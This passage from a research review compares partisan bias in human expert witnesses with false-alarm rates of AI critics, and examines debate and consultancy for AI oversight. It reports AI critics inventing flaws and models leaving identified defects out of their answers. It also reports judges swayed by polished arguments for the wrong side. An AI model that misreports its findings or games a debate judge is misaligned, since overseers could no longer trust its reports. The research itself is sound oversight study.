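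This is weak evidence. The raters saw only files, whereas the experts had usually met the offender, and scoring from files alone may produce higher scores. Two people with the same training and the same documents can also agree closely and both be wrong. The raters agreed much better with the state's experts, at 0.63, in cases where the defence had offered no score. Rufino and colleagues suggest that the offenders the defence chose to have rescored may have been harder to score.

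Boccaccini and colleagues instead tested whether the scores predicted later misconduct among 38 men whom courts had committed. The area under the curve was around 0.70 for both sides. This is the chance that a man who went on to misbehave had a higher score than a man who didn't, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. With only 38 men, each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.17 either way, so a fairly large difference between the sides could have gone unnoticed.

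Both sides' experts ranked the men about equally well, but the state's experts gave them higher scores. Taken at face value, this fits a shift in threshold with no change in discernment. Boccaccini and colleagues conclude that courts may need to interpret a score differently depending on who assigned it. Adjusting for the usual gap, if a court knew it, would help with averages over many cases but would do little for a single offender, because scores from one side alone can differ by more than twenty points.

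### Whether the lean is stronger for criticism

A debate critic looks for faults, so it would be useful to know whether experts lean further when their side needs them to find fault. McAuliff and Arter tested something close to this in a 2016 experiment. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes the experiment, but its headline has the main result backwards. McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl who had allegedly been sexually abused. They randomly varied whether the request came from the prosecution or the defence, and whether the interview was fairly sound or full of suggestive questioning. To help the defence, an expert had to criticise the interview and the child's memory.

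Experts on both sides planned to talk more about weaknesses than strengths. McAuliff and Arter call this a negativity bias and give a plausible reason for it: one bad question can spoil an interview, while a good interview has to be good nearly throughout. Which side hired the experts mattered only when the interview was sound. The prosecution's experts concentrated on the faults of the suggestive interview and the merits of the sound one, while the defence's experts did not shift their focus in this way.

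This is the closest the research comes to a critic who attacks good and bad work alike, and it suggests that false alarms are the larger danger. A partisan critic and a neutral one will object to much the same things when the evidence is plainly bad, but they differ more when there is less to object to. McAuliff and Arter point out that most police interviews fall somewhere between very good and very bad, so experts may favour the side that hired them more often in practice than their two extreme cases suggest.

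Being hired by one side affected the experts' conclusions less than it affected their choice of material. Experts on both sides rated the child's accuracy and the quality of the interview lower when the interview was suggestive, and the client made no significant difference to these ratings. The defence's experts apparently recognised a sound interview and still planned to dwell on its weaknesses, so a court that heard only their testimony would not have learned that they thought well of it.

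*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in Germany. The researchers gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. One group worked for the defence, one for the court, and one for the lawyer who represents the victim alongside the public prosecutor. Participants rated how credible the allegation was and listed the evidence that had influenced them most. The researchers scored each list from −1 (everything on it undermined the allegation) to +1 (everything on it supported the allegation).

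Every group's list was heavily negative. Participants working for the court averaged about −0.75, those for the victim −0.69 and those for the defence −0.88. The difference between the victim's side and the defence was just statistically significant (p = 0.047), but neither differed significantly from the court's group. The credibility ratings differed in the expected direction, but not quite significantly (p = 0.060). The two p-values are too close to give good reason to think that participants favoured their own side when choosing evidence but not when rating credibility.

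The defence's group differed from the court's group by twice as much as the victim's group did. This would fit a stronger lean towards criticism, but in a sample this size the difference could easily be due to chance. The scale also had little room left at the critical end, since 26 of the 31 participants in one of the defence groups already scored exactly −1. German rules explain some of the negativity, because experts must rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible. The experiments don't settle whether working for a side shifts experts more towards criticism than towards approval, but both show that experts focus mostly on faults even without being told to attack.

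### Attempts to remove the lean

The obvious remedy is to tell experts to consider both sides. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023) at Maastricht University tested this in three experiments with 143, 139 and 123 students, reported in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*. The students played expert witnesses in the case of a father whose seven-year-old daughter had accused him of sexual abuse. Each student received a letter of appointment, then a file of conflicting evidence. The defence's letter emphasised reasons to doubt the accusation, and the prosecution's letter emphasised reasons to believe it.

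In all three experiments, students who worked for the defence found the girl's allegations less reliable, with a medium-sized effect (d = 0.47). In the second, some students also had to look for points both for and against the reliability of her statements, using a form for taking notes. In the third, some had to consider three specific accounts of what might have happened. Neither instruction removed the difference, though the samples may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The letters naming the client also argued that side's case, so some of the lean may have come from reading one side's argument first.

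Arbiyah and colleagues wondered whether the instruction had come too late, after the students had read the file and made up their minds. They presented the alternative account before the file, first to some of 150 students who had no client and then to some of 205 students, most of whom had a letter from one side. It made no clear difference in either experiment. But as Otzipka and Volbert point out, the same letters produced no lean this time, so the remedy had nothing to remove. This also makes the lean itself look less dependable, at least among students who know they are playing a part.

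Attempts to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, have had mixed results. Arbiyah and colleagues cite a study by Rassin in which reading about a second suspect in a murder case changed nobody's judgement of the first. Participants became less convinced of the first suspect's guilt only when they had to work through on paper how well each police finding fitted someone else. This would suggest that a general reminder is too weak and that experts have to build the other case themselves.

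Otzipka and Volbert tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Heuer devised for intelligence analysts, which forces experts to compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. The analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Participants had three hypotheses: the abuse happened, the child was lying, or someone had influenced her account. They marked each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each hypothesis, and struck out any that bore equally on all three. They then favoured the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most evidence for it.

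The method made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. On the −1 to +1 scale, the gap between the defence's participants and the victim's was 0.14 without the table and 0.23 with it. This may be because the participants filled in the table themselves. An expert who already favours one side can decide which evidence to enter and whether it counts as inconsistent, so the table can reflect the same bias.

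The comparison was demanding because participants without the table were told to follow the German standards, which already require them to test other explanations. Otzipka and Volbert had also wanted 206 participants but settled for fewer because too many applicants lacked the necessary knowledge. Their sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but not a small one.

Participants also rated the difficulty of the case on a scale from 0 to 100. Those working for the defence put it at about 35, while those working for the court, whose letter had set out both sides, put it at 48. Both groups had read the same deliberately ambiguous file. The one-sided brief seems to have made an uncertain case look easier, which is worrying if a judge takes an expert's confidence as a sign of strong evidence.

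All these remedies depend on partisan experts correcting themselves, and experts who think that only their colleagues are biased have little reason to try. Courts can instead change who instructs the expert, or make opposing experts confront each other. Some Australian courts bring the experts for all sides together to work out their differences.

### From hired experts to AI critics

Otzipka and Volbert list three ways a client may sway an expert. Being hired makes experts feel part of a team, they focus on the evidence that suits the client, and they depend on the client for money. These apply to AI critics to different degrees.

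Money has no direct equivalent within a single debate, since a model receives no fee and has no prospect of further work. But a developer who trains a critic on debate verdicts rewards it for winning over many thousands of debates, which could have a stronger effect than a lawyer's hint about future work. Training would also act earlier, because it shapes the critic's habits, while the lawyer in the 2013 experiment had 15 minutes to influence experts whose habits were long established.

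Concern for their reputation can discourage experts from favouring the side that hired them. A psychologist who exaggerates in a report may have to explain it under cross-examination years later. An AI critic that keeps no memory of earlier debates has no similar reason to avoid exaggerating, unless the developer records which of its objections failed and uses that record in training.

The largest difference between these experts and an AI critic with an assigned side is in their instructions. The experts leaned despite a duty to be objective, whereas the critic is following its instructions when it leans. A gap of three points on a psychopathy scale therefore can't be used to estimate how much an AI critic would exaggerate. Whether the critic has anything like team loyalty may not matter much, since the instruction alone can produce the same behaviour. The human findings apply more closely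 to a critic whose developer asks for an impartial review but lets it see which side wants the review.

Narrowed attention is the most likely of the three to carry over to models, because it doesn't depend on a fee or a client. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study persuaded themselves even though nobody was paying them to win. A model that starts by listing reasons why a program must be wrong might likewise treat that list as its evidence, but only experiments on models can settle whether it does.

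Selection also affects AI debate, where the developer does the selecting. A developer who generates three critiques of the same answer and submits the most damaging one is like a lawyer who consults three experts and calls one. Even if each critique is an honest attempt, the one the judge sees will overstate the flaws on average. To correct for this, the judge would need to know how many critiques the developer had discarded.

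AI critics are much easier to study than human experts. Murrie and Boccaccini had to deceive more than a hundred professionals and could assign each of them to only one side. Boccaccini doubted that they could ever repeat the study, since "nobody's going to believe it". A researcher can assign the same AI model to each side in turn, because it keeps no memory of the first run when it starts the second.

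## How often AI critics report flaws that are not there

AI critics report flaws that are not there even when they have no side to argue, and this false alarm rate is the baseline for measuring how much having a side increases the rate. Measured rates range from under 1% to about 90% of sound inputs. Some of this range comes from differences in the model and the task, and some from whether researchers asked for only a verdict, a verdict with reasons and fixes, or no review at all.

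### A critic trained on planted bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques pointing out errors in answers to questions. McAleese and colleagues developed the idea with CriticGPT, a code critic from the GPT-4 family. They used larger models, took their programs from real requests to ChatGPT, and added reinforcement learning from human feedback.

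Raters struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique of a program, and they may not notice what the critique leaves out. So OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

The same contractor then compared three AI critiques of the altered program with one based on their own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, and gave separate ratings for coverage and for invented or trivial bugs. They also gave each critique an overall rating, and training used a prediction of that rating as the reward.

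Raters could check each critique against the planted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. The researchers attributed this to raters agreeing less when they had no known bug to refer to.

Most of the programs used to train CriticGPT contained a bug, so it had few chances to learn when to find nothing wrong. The main tests also used faulty programs, so they measured how often a critique of faulty code included an invented bug, not how often CriticGPT reports bugs in correct code.

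McAleese and colleagues came closest to the second measurement when they tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the critique had found something serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no critique lowered the rating about as much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was finding flaws that people had missed, but roughly three-quarters of its objections to these answers were wrong, minor or unconvincing.

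The researchers control the length of a critique with a search procedure. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the program. The search makes the model start another quotation even where it would have stopped, generates four continuations, and keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

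predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

Raising the bonus lowers the critic's threshold for reporting a flaw. The standard setting produces about four comments. Nobody knows which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would take a separate round of data collection and training, and the researchers lacked the resources for that.

The search demands faults by making the model quote a passage before it says what is wrong with it. Reinforcement learning instead made the model more cautious. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT and its claims were more often right, though it could also leave out more of the serious problems. Training doesn't have to make a critic invent flaws if raters can recognise the invented ones and mark them down.

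The contractors also removed some of the false alarms. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and they often deleted comments but less often added them. These teams of contractor and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's but more than the unaided contractors', so even careful reviewers who could test the claims let some false ones through.

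### When the reviewer must explain and repair

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen took more than 700 programming tasks from three standard benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). They paired a correct program for each task with a buggy one. Five models read the task and one program, then decided whether the program met the requirement without running it or seeing any tests.

They did this with three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation, whichever answer the model gave. The third asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected under each prompt, in that order.

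| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

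GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, the longest prompt led it to reject 77 more correct programs and catch the four buggy ones it had previously accepted, or about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. On MBPP, the ratio was about 14 to one. Half of the programs in this study were buggy, which makes the critic's objections look more reliable than they would be if bugs were rarer. If only one program in ten had a bug, 29% of GPT-4o's objections on HumanEval would be right under the shortest prompt and 13% under the longest.

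Claude's threshold seems to have shifted, with little change in its discernment. Between the shortest prompt and the longest, its discernment, calculated with the signal-detection formulas, rose from 2.6 to 2.9 on HumanEval and from 1.9 to 2.0 on QuixBugs, and stayed at 1.3 on MBPP. GPT-4o's discernment can't be calculated reliably with these formulas because it rejected every buggy program on HumanEval under the longest prompt.

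Requiring an explanation raised false alarms sharply for GPT-4o and Llama, but lowered them for Mistral on all three benchmarks and made little difference to Gemini. Requesting a repair had a more consistent effect, since all five models rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest. However, when Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again, Gemini rejected 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% of the correct programs, slightly fewer than under the shortest, so its earlier increase may have been chance. The other four models showed the increase both times.

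Llama, the smallest model, was barely reviewing at all. Under the longest prompt it rejected 77.5% of the correct QuixBugs programs and 70% of the buggy ones, so its objections told the reader nothing. (QuixBugs has only 40 programs of each kind, and the gap between those two figures is three programs.)

The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so writing out reasons for a rejection comes too late to influence the verdict. The prompt's wording may be the cause instead. Its second and third steps apply only if the answer is no, so a model that answers yes leaves most of the form blank. Models trained to complete tasks might lean towards no because it gives them more to do. This is a guess, and it could be tested with a prompt that requires equal work after a yes.

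Some of the rejections may also be defensible, because a short task description can allow more than one reading and the benchmark counts only one as correct.

### The reasons the models gave

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, the model relied on a requirement that was not in the task. In 13.2%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and in 11.7%, it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

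A judge can easily dismiss a complaint about variable names, but can't tell a false claim about a program's logic from a true one until somebody works through the code. False claims of boundary errors are an example. Boundary errors are common in real programs, and Jin and Chen suggest that the models may treat this as proof that the program in front of them contains one.

The explanations were sometimes wrong even when the verdict was right. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program under the longest prompt, their explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases, usually by saying that the program would return a wrong result. They identified the kind of bug correctly in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In a debate, misidentifying the bug could get a broken program accepted, because the defender can truthfully reply that the alleged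 mistake isn't there.

A few outputs contradicted themselves. Among 61 such outputs from GPT-4o, 93% rejected a program that the accompanying explanation described as fine. A judge could catch these contradictions only by reading the explanations, not by counting verdicts.

### Running the critic's own repair

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the critic's repair as a test of its objection. If a program really is broken, the corrected version should behave differently from the original. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description, and four things can happen:

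- Both versions pass and give the same outputs. The repair was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the program.
- The original passes and the repaired version fails. The critic has broken a working program, so the filter accepts the original.
- The original fails and the repaired version passes. The objection stands.
- Both fail. The extra tests may demand too much, so the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the objection stands.

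The filter cut the average false alarm rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Misses rose in most cases, by at most 2.5 percentage points, because some buggy programs pass a limited set of tests.

These results overstate how well the filter would work elsewhere. It relies on the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has good tests for a program can run them without a critic. Correct programs should pass those tests, so many of the false alarms that survived the filter presumably came from tests written by GPT-4o wrongly failing correct code. A fairer trial would use only tests that someone could write without knowing the answer.

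Comparing the original program with the critic's repaired version doesn't depend on the benchmark. If the repair never changes what the program does, the critic hasn't shown that anything was wrong. There is no equally easy comparison for proofs and essays.

### Newer reviewers and other kinds of work

The models in that study are now old, and HumanEval tasks are short. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) used 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of them. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer.

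| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reviewing itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 |

The self-reviewer caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, about one in five of the self-reviewer's objections would have been right.

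gpt-oss-20b's rate of rejecting correct answers was low partly because Tanveer could not read 16 of its 100 reviews and counted them as acceptances. Even if all 16 had rejected correct answers, the rate would have been 33%, just below the self-reviewer's, so the gap is probably real but may be much smaller than it looks. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and a strict reviewer might reasonably object to steps it couldn't see.

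After each rejection, the first model could revise its answer once. It ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken objections to its correct answers and changed the other three answers from right to wrong. Mistaken objections did harm only when the model accepted them, so the final accuracy did not show how poor the criticism was.

When a math problem has a numerical answer, it is clear which objections are false. This is harder to establish for longer documents. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song took 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5.4 reviewed them under ten arrangements. Only 21% to 35% of the flaws they reported matched a planted error.

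The remaining reports may not all have been false alarms, because the originals may have contained mistakes that nobody planted, and reviewers got no credit for finding those. A program matched comments to planted mistakes by comparing line numbers and keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The program could also give credit for a comment just because it referred to the right line. The precision figures are therefore rough, and the share of false alarms was probably lower than they suggest.

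When the reviewer was a different model from the author, it labeled as major or critical 70.0% of the reported flaws that matched planted ones, but also 54.7% of those that didn't. A serious label therefore multiplied the odds that a flaw was one of the planted ones by only about 1.3. When Claude reviewed its own work, the figures were 54.5% and 28.2%, and the label multiplied the odds by about 1.9. In this study, starting with the critical items would have helped a judge with little time only slightly.

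About 9% of the unmatched reports from other models seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist. A reviewer trained before a product came out could make that mistake sincerely, and the defender would need outside evidence to rebut the claim.

A very small trial in research mathematics had similar results. The critic in *ProofCouncil*, built on GPT-5.5-Pro, helped keep out wrong proofs on almost all the problems, but it kept rejecting one sound proof. That proof was one of six that needed at most minor revisions, so a critic that insists on completeness may have had a legitimate complaint about it. On another problem, the critic that had followed the work from round to round accepted an incomplete solution seven times, while a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier rounds rejected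 it every time. The long exchange with the author seems to have made the first critic more lenient.

False alarms can also get past reviewers whose job is to disprove them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents try to disprove reports of security flaws. One report claimed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a weakness that lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to malformed ones. More than 80 agents unanimously endorsed the report, including those assigned to attack it. A single practical test then showed that the weakness did not exist. The agents' agreement was poor evidence, presumably because they all misunderstood the code in the same way.

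### Models that nobody asked to find fault

Rates of false criticism are lowest in tests that ask the model to answer a request and leave criticism optional. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 400 pairs of requests to a recommendation assistant. One request in each pair is sound and the other has a defect, such as asking for a book in large type when the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 4,400 responses to the sound requests and wrongly objected in 24 of them (0.55%). They also missed about half of the defects.

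Those requests were easy to recognise as sound because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them to have one clear answer in the data provided, and each checked the other's work. The models also held back some criticism. Across the whole benchmark, when a model identified a defect while reasoning, it left the defect out of its answer 27% of the time.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check using 639 valid questions with images, and the models differed much more. GPT-5-mini, two Gemini 3 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.9% to 2.0% of the valid questions and caught 25% to 40% of the defective ones. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family flagged 19% to 22% of the valid questions and caught 53% to 59% of the defective ones.

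Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which models that catch more errors also criticise more sound questions. A lower threshold for criticism would produce that pattern, but it doesn't fully explain it, because the Qwen models were also worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Their discernment scores, calculated with signal-detection formulas, were 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the other models.

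Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in two of these studies. It objected to 1.6% of valid questions without being asked for criticism, and it rejected between 26% and 62% of correct programs when Jin and Chen asked for a review. The request for a review can't explain the whole gap, because the tasks were also very different. Two models had also confirmed that each of the 639 questions was valid, which removed the borderline cases where a false alarm is most likely. Still, a rate measured on models acting as helpful assistants can't be used to predict how the same models behave as critics.

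### Being asked for faults and having a side

The reviewers in the studies of code and mathematics gained nothing from being believed. They had to produce a review, sometimes with reasons and repairs, but they weren't trying to win a debate against an opponent before a judge. A critic arguing for a side has more reason to exaggerate, but it also has a reason for restraint that these reviewers lacked, because it may lose the debate if the defender can easily refute its objection. The reviewers' false-alarm rates therefore don't show even whether giving a critic a side would raise or lower the rate.

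The people who sent security reports to curl, rather than the models they used, had a stake in the outcome, since each report might have earned them a bounty. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5% before the bounty programme closed. But the submitters chose which of a model's claims to send, and there is no record of what the same models would have reported without a bounty.

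Few studies seem to run the direct test cleanly, changing only the instruction to attack, but two come close. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) compares reviewers in the role of an ordinary senior engineer with reviewers in the role of an attacker, but the attacker must also name a specific type of weakness before rejecting anything, so the role and the burden of proof change together. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) comes closer. It keeps the task and output format the same and varies whether the prompt is neutral, suggests that the code has a bug, or suggests that it has none. However, a hint that a bug exists is information that could reasonably make even an impartial reviewer more suspicious.

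A direct test of whether taking a side makes AI critics report more false flaws will need to keep both the model and the required output the same. An attacking critic has to give reasons, and Jin and Chen's results suggest that the form of the request can matter as much as any side. With no side to argue, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and repair the flaws it reported. Suppose it rejected 75% when told to attack the programs as well as explain and repair the flaws. That would be almost no evidence of partisanship compared with the 73%, though it would look like strong evidence if compared with the 26%, where the required output was different.

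## What assigning a side does to an AI's arguments

The nearest AI equivalent of Murrie and Boccaccini's experiment with a false client is to have a language model summarise the same document for different people. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) did this with court decisions in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*. Models writing for one party left out more of the facts than models writing as a judge.

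### Summaries written for a client

Cho and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. In criminal cases, the models summarised each decision as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. In private disputes, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The prosecutor was not a true partisan, because Swiss law requires prosecutors to weigh evidence on both sides and the prompt repeated that duty.

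Other AI models listed the relevant facts in each decision and labelled each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party (the defence in criminal cases, the plaintiff in private ones). They then checked whether each summary included each fact, regardless of wording. This gave two measures for each summary: the share of all facts it kept, and a favourability score, which is the share of favourable facts it kept minus the share of unfavourable ones. The researchers applied the same method to the court's legal reasoning.

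The party lawyers' summaries contained fewer of the facts, even though o1 wrote far more in those roles (670 words on average for a defence lawyer, 380 for a judge). But the facts they kept hardly favoured the client. The defence summaries scored 0.01 or 0.04 for favourability, depending on which model did the labeling. Summaries written with no role favoured the defence slightly more, at 0.05. The difference between roles was clearer for the court's reasoning, where the defence summaries scored about 0.07 higher than the prosecutor's.

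Three people with Swiss legal training rated the summaries of ten cases and also found fewer facts in the party lawyers' versions. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with less than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. The raters were probably responding to the arguments and rebuttals in the text, which a count of facts doesn't capture.

The prompts make it hard to say how much of the omission came from having a side. The judge and the prosecutor had to summarise the facts first, while the party lawyers had to give their client's arguments, then the facts that supported them, then answers to likely objections. A neutral author who followed the party lawyers' outline would probably leave out facts too. Most of the omissions had nothing to do with having a side. In a preliminary test, another model compared o1's summaries with an expert's and scored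 them from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what they left out. The judge's summaries averaged 6.5 and the party lawyers' about 7.0.

Cho and colleagues counted omissions but did not look for false statements, so their results concern critics who make true statements but leave out relevant facts. A defender can answer such critics fairly easily.

### Models that drop their side

A model may also fail to argue for the side it is assigned. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026), a small single-author study, tested this in a system that rates political statements. The 30 English statements included claims that a $20 minimum wage would cut poverty without significant job losses and that the death penalty deters violent crime. One model was assigned to assess each statement critically, another to take a balanced view and a third to give it the benefit of the doubt. Each model assessed every statement five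 times. A fourth model, Mistral Large, then classified the stance of each of the 450 assessments.

The critical model kept its role in 80% of texts, the balanced model in 89%, and the charitable model in only 10%. Of the charitable model's 150 texts, 69 came across as critical and 66 as balanced. This doesn't show that models in general are better at attacking than defending, because each role belonged to a different model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the gap between 80% and 10% could be a difference between Gemini and Claude. The models also received a fact-check of each statement, with a rule that it "ALWAYS takes precedence" when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Many of the statements were sweeping enough for a fact-check to contradict them, and in those cases the rule made the charitable role harder to keep.

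Dietrich then rewrote the charitable prompt to ask for whatever was valid or understandable in a statement, even if the fact-check contradicted it. Claude now kept the role in 39% of texts, and Mistral Large, given the same prompt, in 67%. So changing the wording and changing the model each made a difference of almost 30 percentage points. (Mistral was classifying its own texts in this comparison, which may have flattered it.)

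A separate test of the critical role is more relevant to debate. Gemini wrote about each statement and scored its factual quality from −2 to +2. Its text was always critical when it gave a score of −2, critical 78% of the time when it gave −1, and never critical in the 56 texts where it scored the facts as neutral or sound. In the original runs, Gemini was supposed to criticise a statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view that mainstream economics supports. It endorsed the statement in two of the five runs.

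Dietrich concludes that a model's view of the facts overrides its role. This is partly circular, because the same model produced the score and the text together, and a run in which it went along with the attack would also tend to include a low score. Still, the instruction to criticise failed in about half of the 150 texts in this test, so such an instruction doesn't guarantee criticism.

A critic that stops attacking when it finds nothing wrong will raise fewer false alarms. But if the debate was designed around a determined attacker, it no longer has one, and the judge may not know that. To prevent this, many debate prompts forbid the debaters to concede.

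### Arguing against belief

A critic that is not allowed to concede will sometimes have to attack an answer it would otherwise accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how this affects a model's arguments. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. They call this a relatively weak measure of belief, but it identifies the answer a model gives when nobody has assigned it a side.

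The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Their instructions were to treat winning as the primary objective and not to abandon their stance. In the main version, each debater argued both positions on every question. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had originally given, both in debate and in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

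In a second test, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written about the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent.

So the models won more often with arguments that looked worse. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that the better-looking arguments are like human lies, which take effort and are often longer and more elaborate, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to machines. They also take the debate results as support for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

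The judge's own opinions may explain much of the first result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question in the main version, across different debaters and orders of presentation, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same stance. Random verdicts would have produced about 58%. The researchers kept only questions on which the models had firm answers, and most models, including the judge, probably agree on many of these. A debater arguing for its own belief would then often be arguing for the judge's opinion too.

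This would also reconcile the two results, because the tests measured different things. The debate judge decided which stance was right, so its own view mattered. GPT-5-chat judged which argument was clearer or better supported, and defending an unpopular answer requires more explanation. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it had no correct answers to check against and no human judges.

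If this is right, it is a problem for debates with assigned critics. The judge's prior opinion protected it from polished arguments for the less plausible side. But debate is meant for questions on which the judge has no reliable opinion, and on those questions polished arguments may sway it more. A critic attacking a correct program could produce a clear, well-supported objection that the judge has no independent reason to doubt.

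### Letting the AI choose

Early experiments on AI debate assigned each debater and consultant a side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises these experiments as finding that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But that comparison provides little evidence about an AI that sincerely holds a mistaken view.

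Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in 2024 to deal with this. Kenton and colleagues tried it later that year on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant. The judges, most of them weaker models, were as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Their verdicts would be useless for training, because the consultant would be rewarded as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

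In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced, the judges followed the first debater's choice less often than in open consultancy, which has no critic. They did a little worse when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong. Because the opponent in open debate is assigned its side, these two differences roughly measure the harm and the benefit of adding an assigned critic.

Whether an assigned critic improves overall accuracy depends on how often the first debater is right. Kenton and colleagues found that the first debater was right on 88% of questions about a text, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on its correct choices had to be offset by a gain of more than seven points on its wrong ones. On questions with images it was right 71% of the time, so a gain of about two and a half points was enough. A more accurate first debater makes an assigned critic harder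 to justify on accuracy alone, although a developer who fears missed errors more than false alarms might accept the loss.

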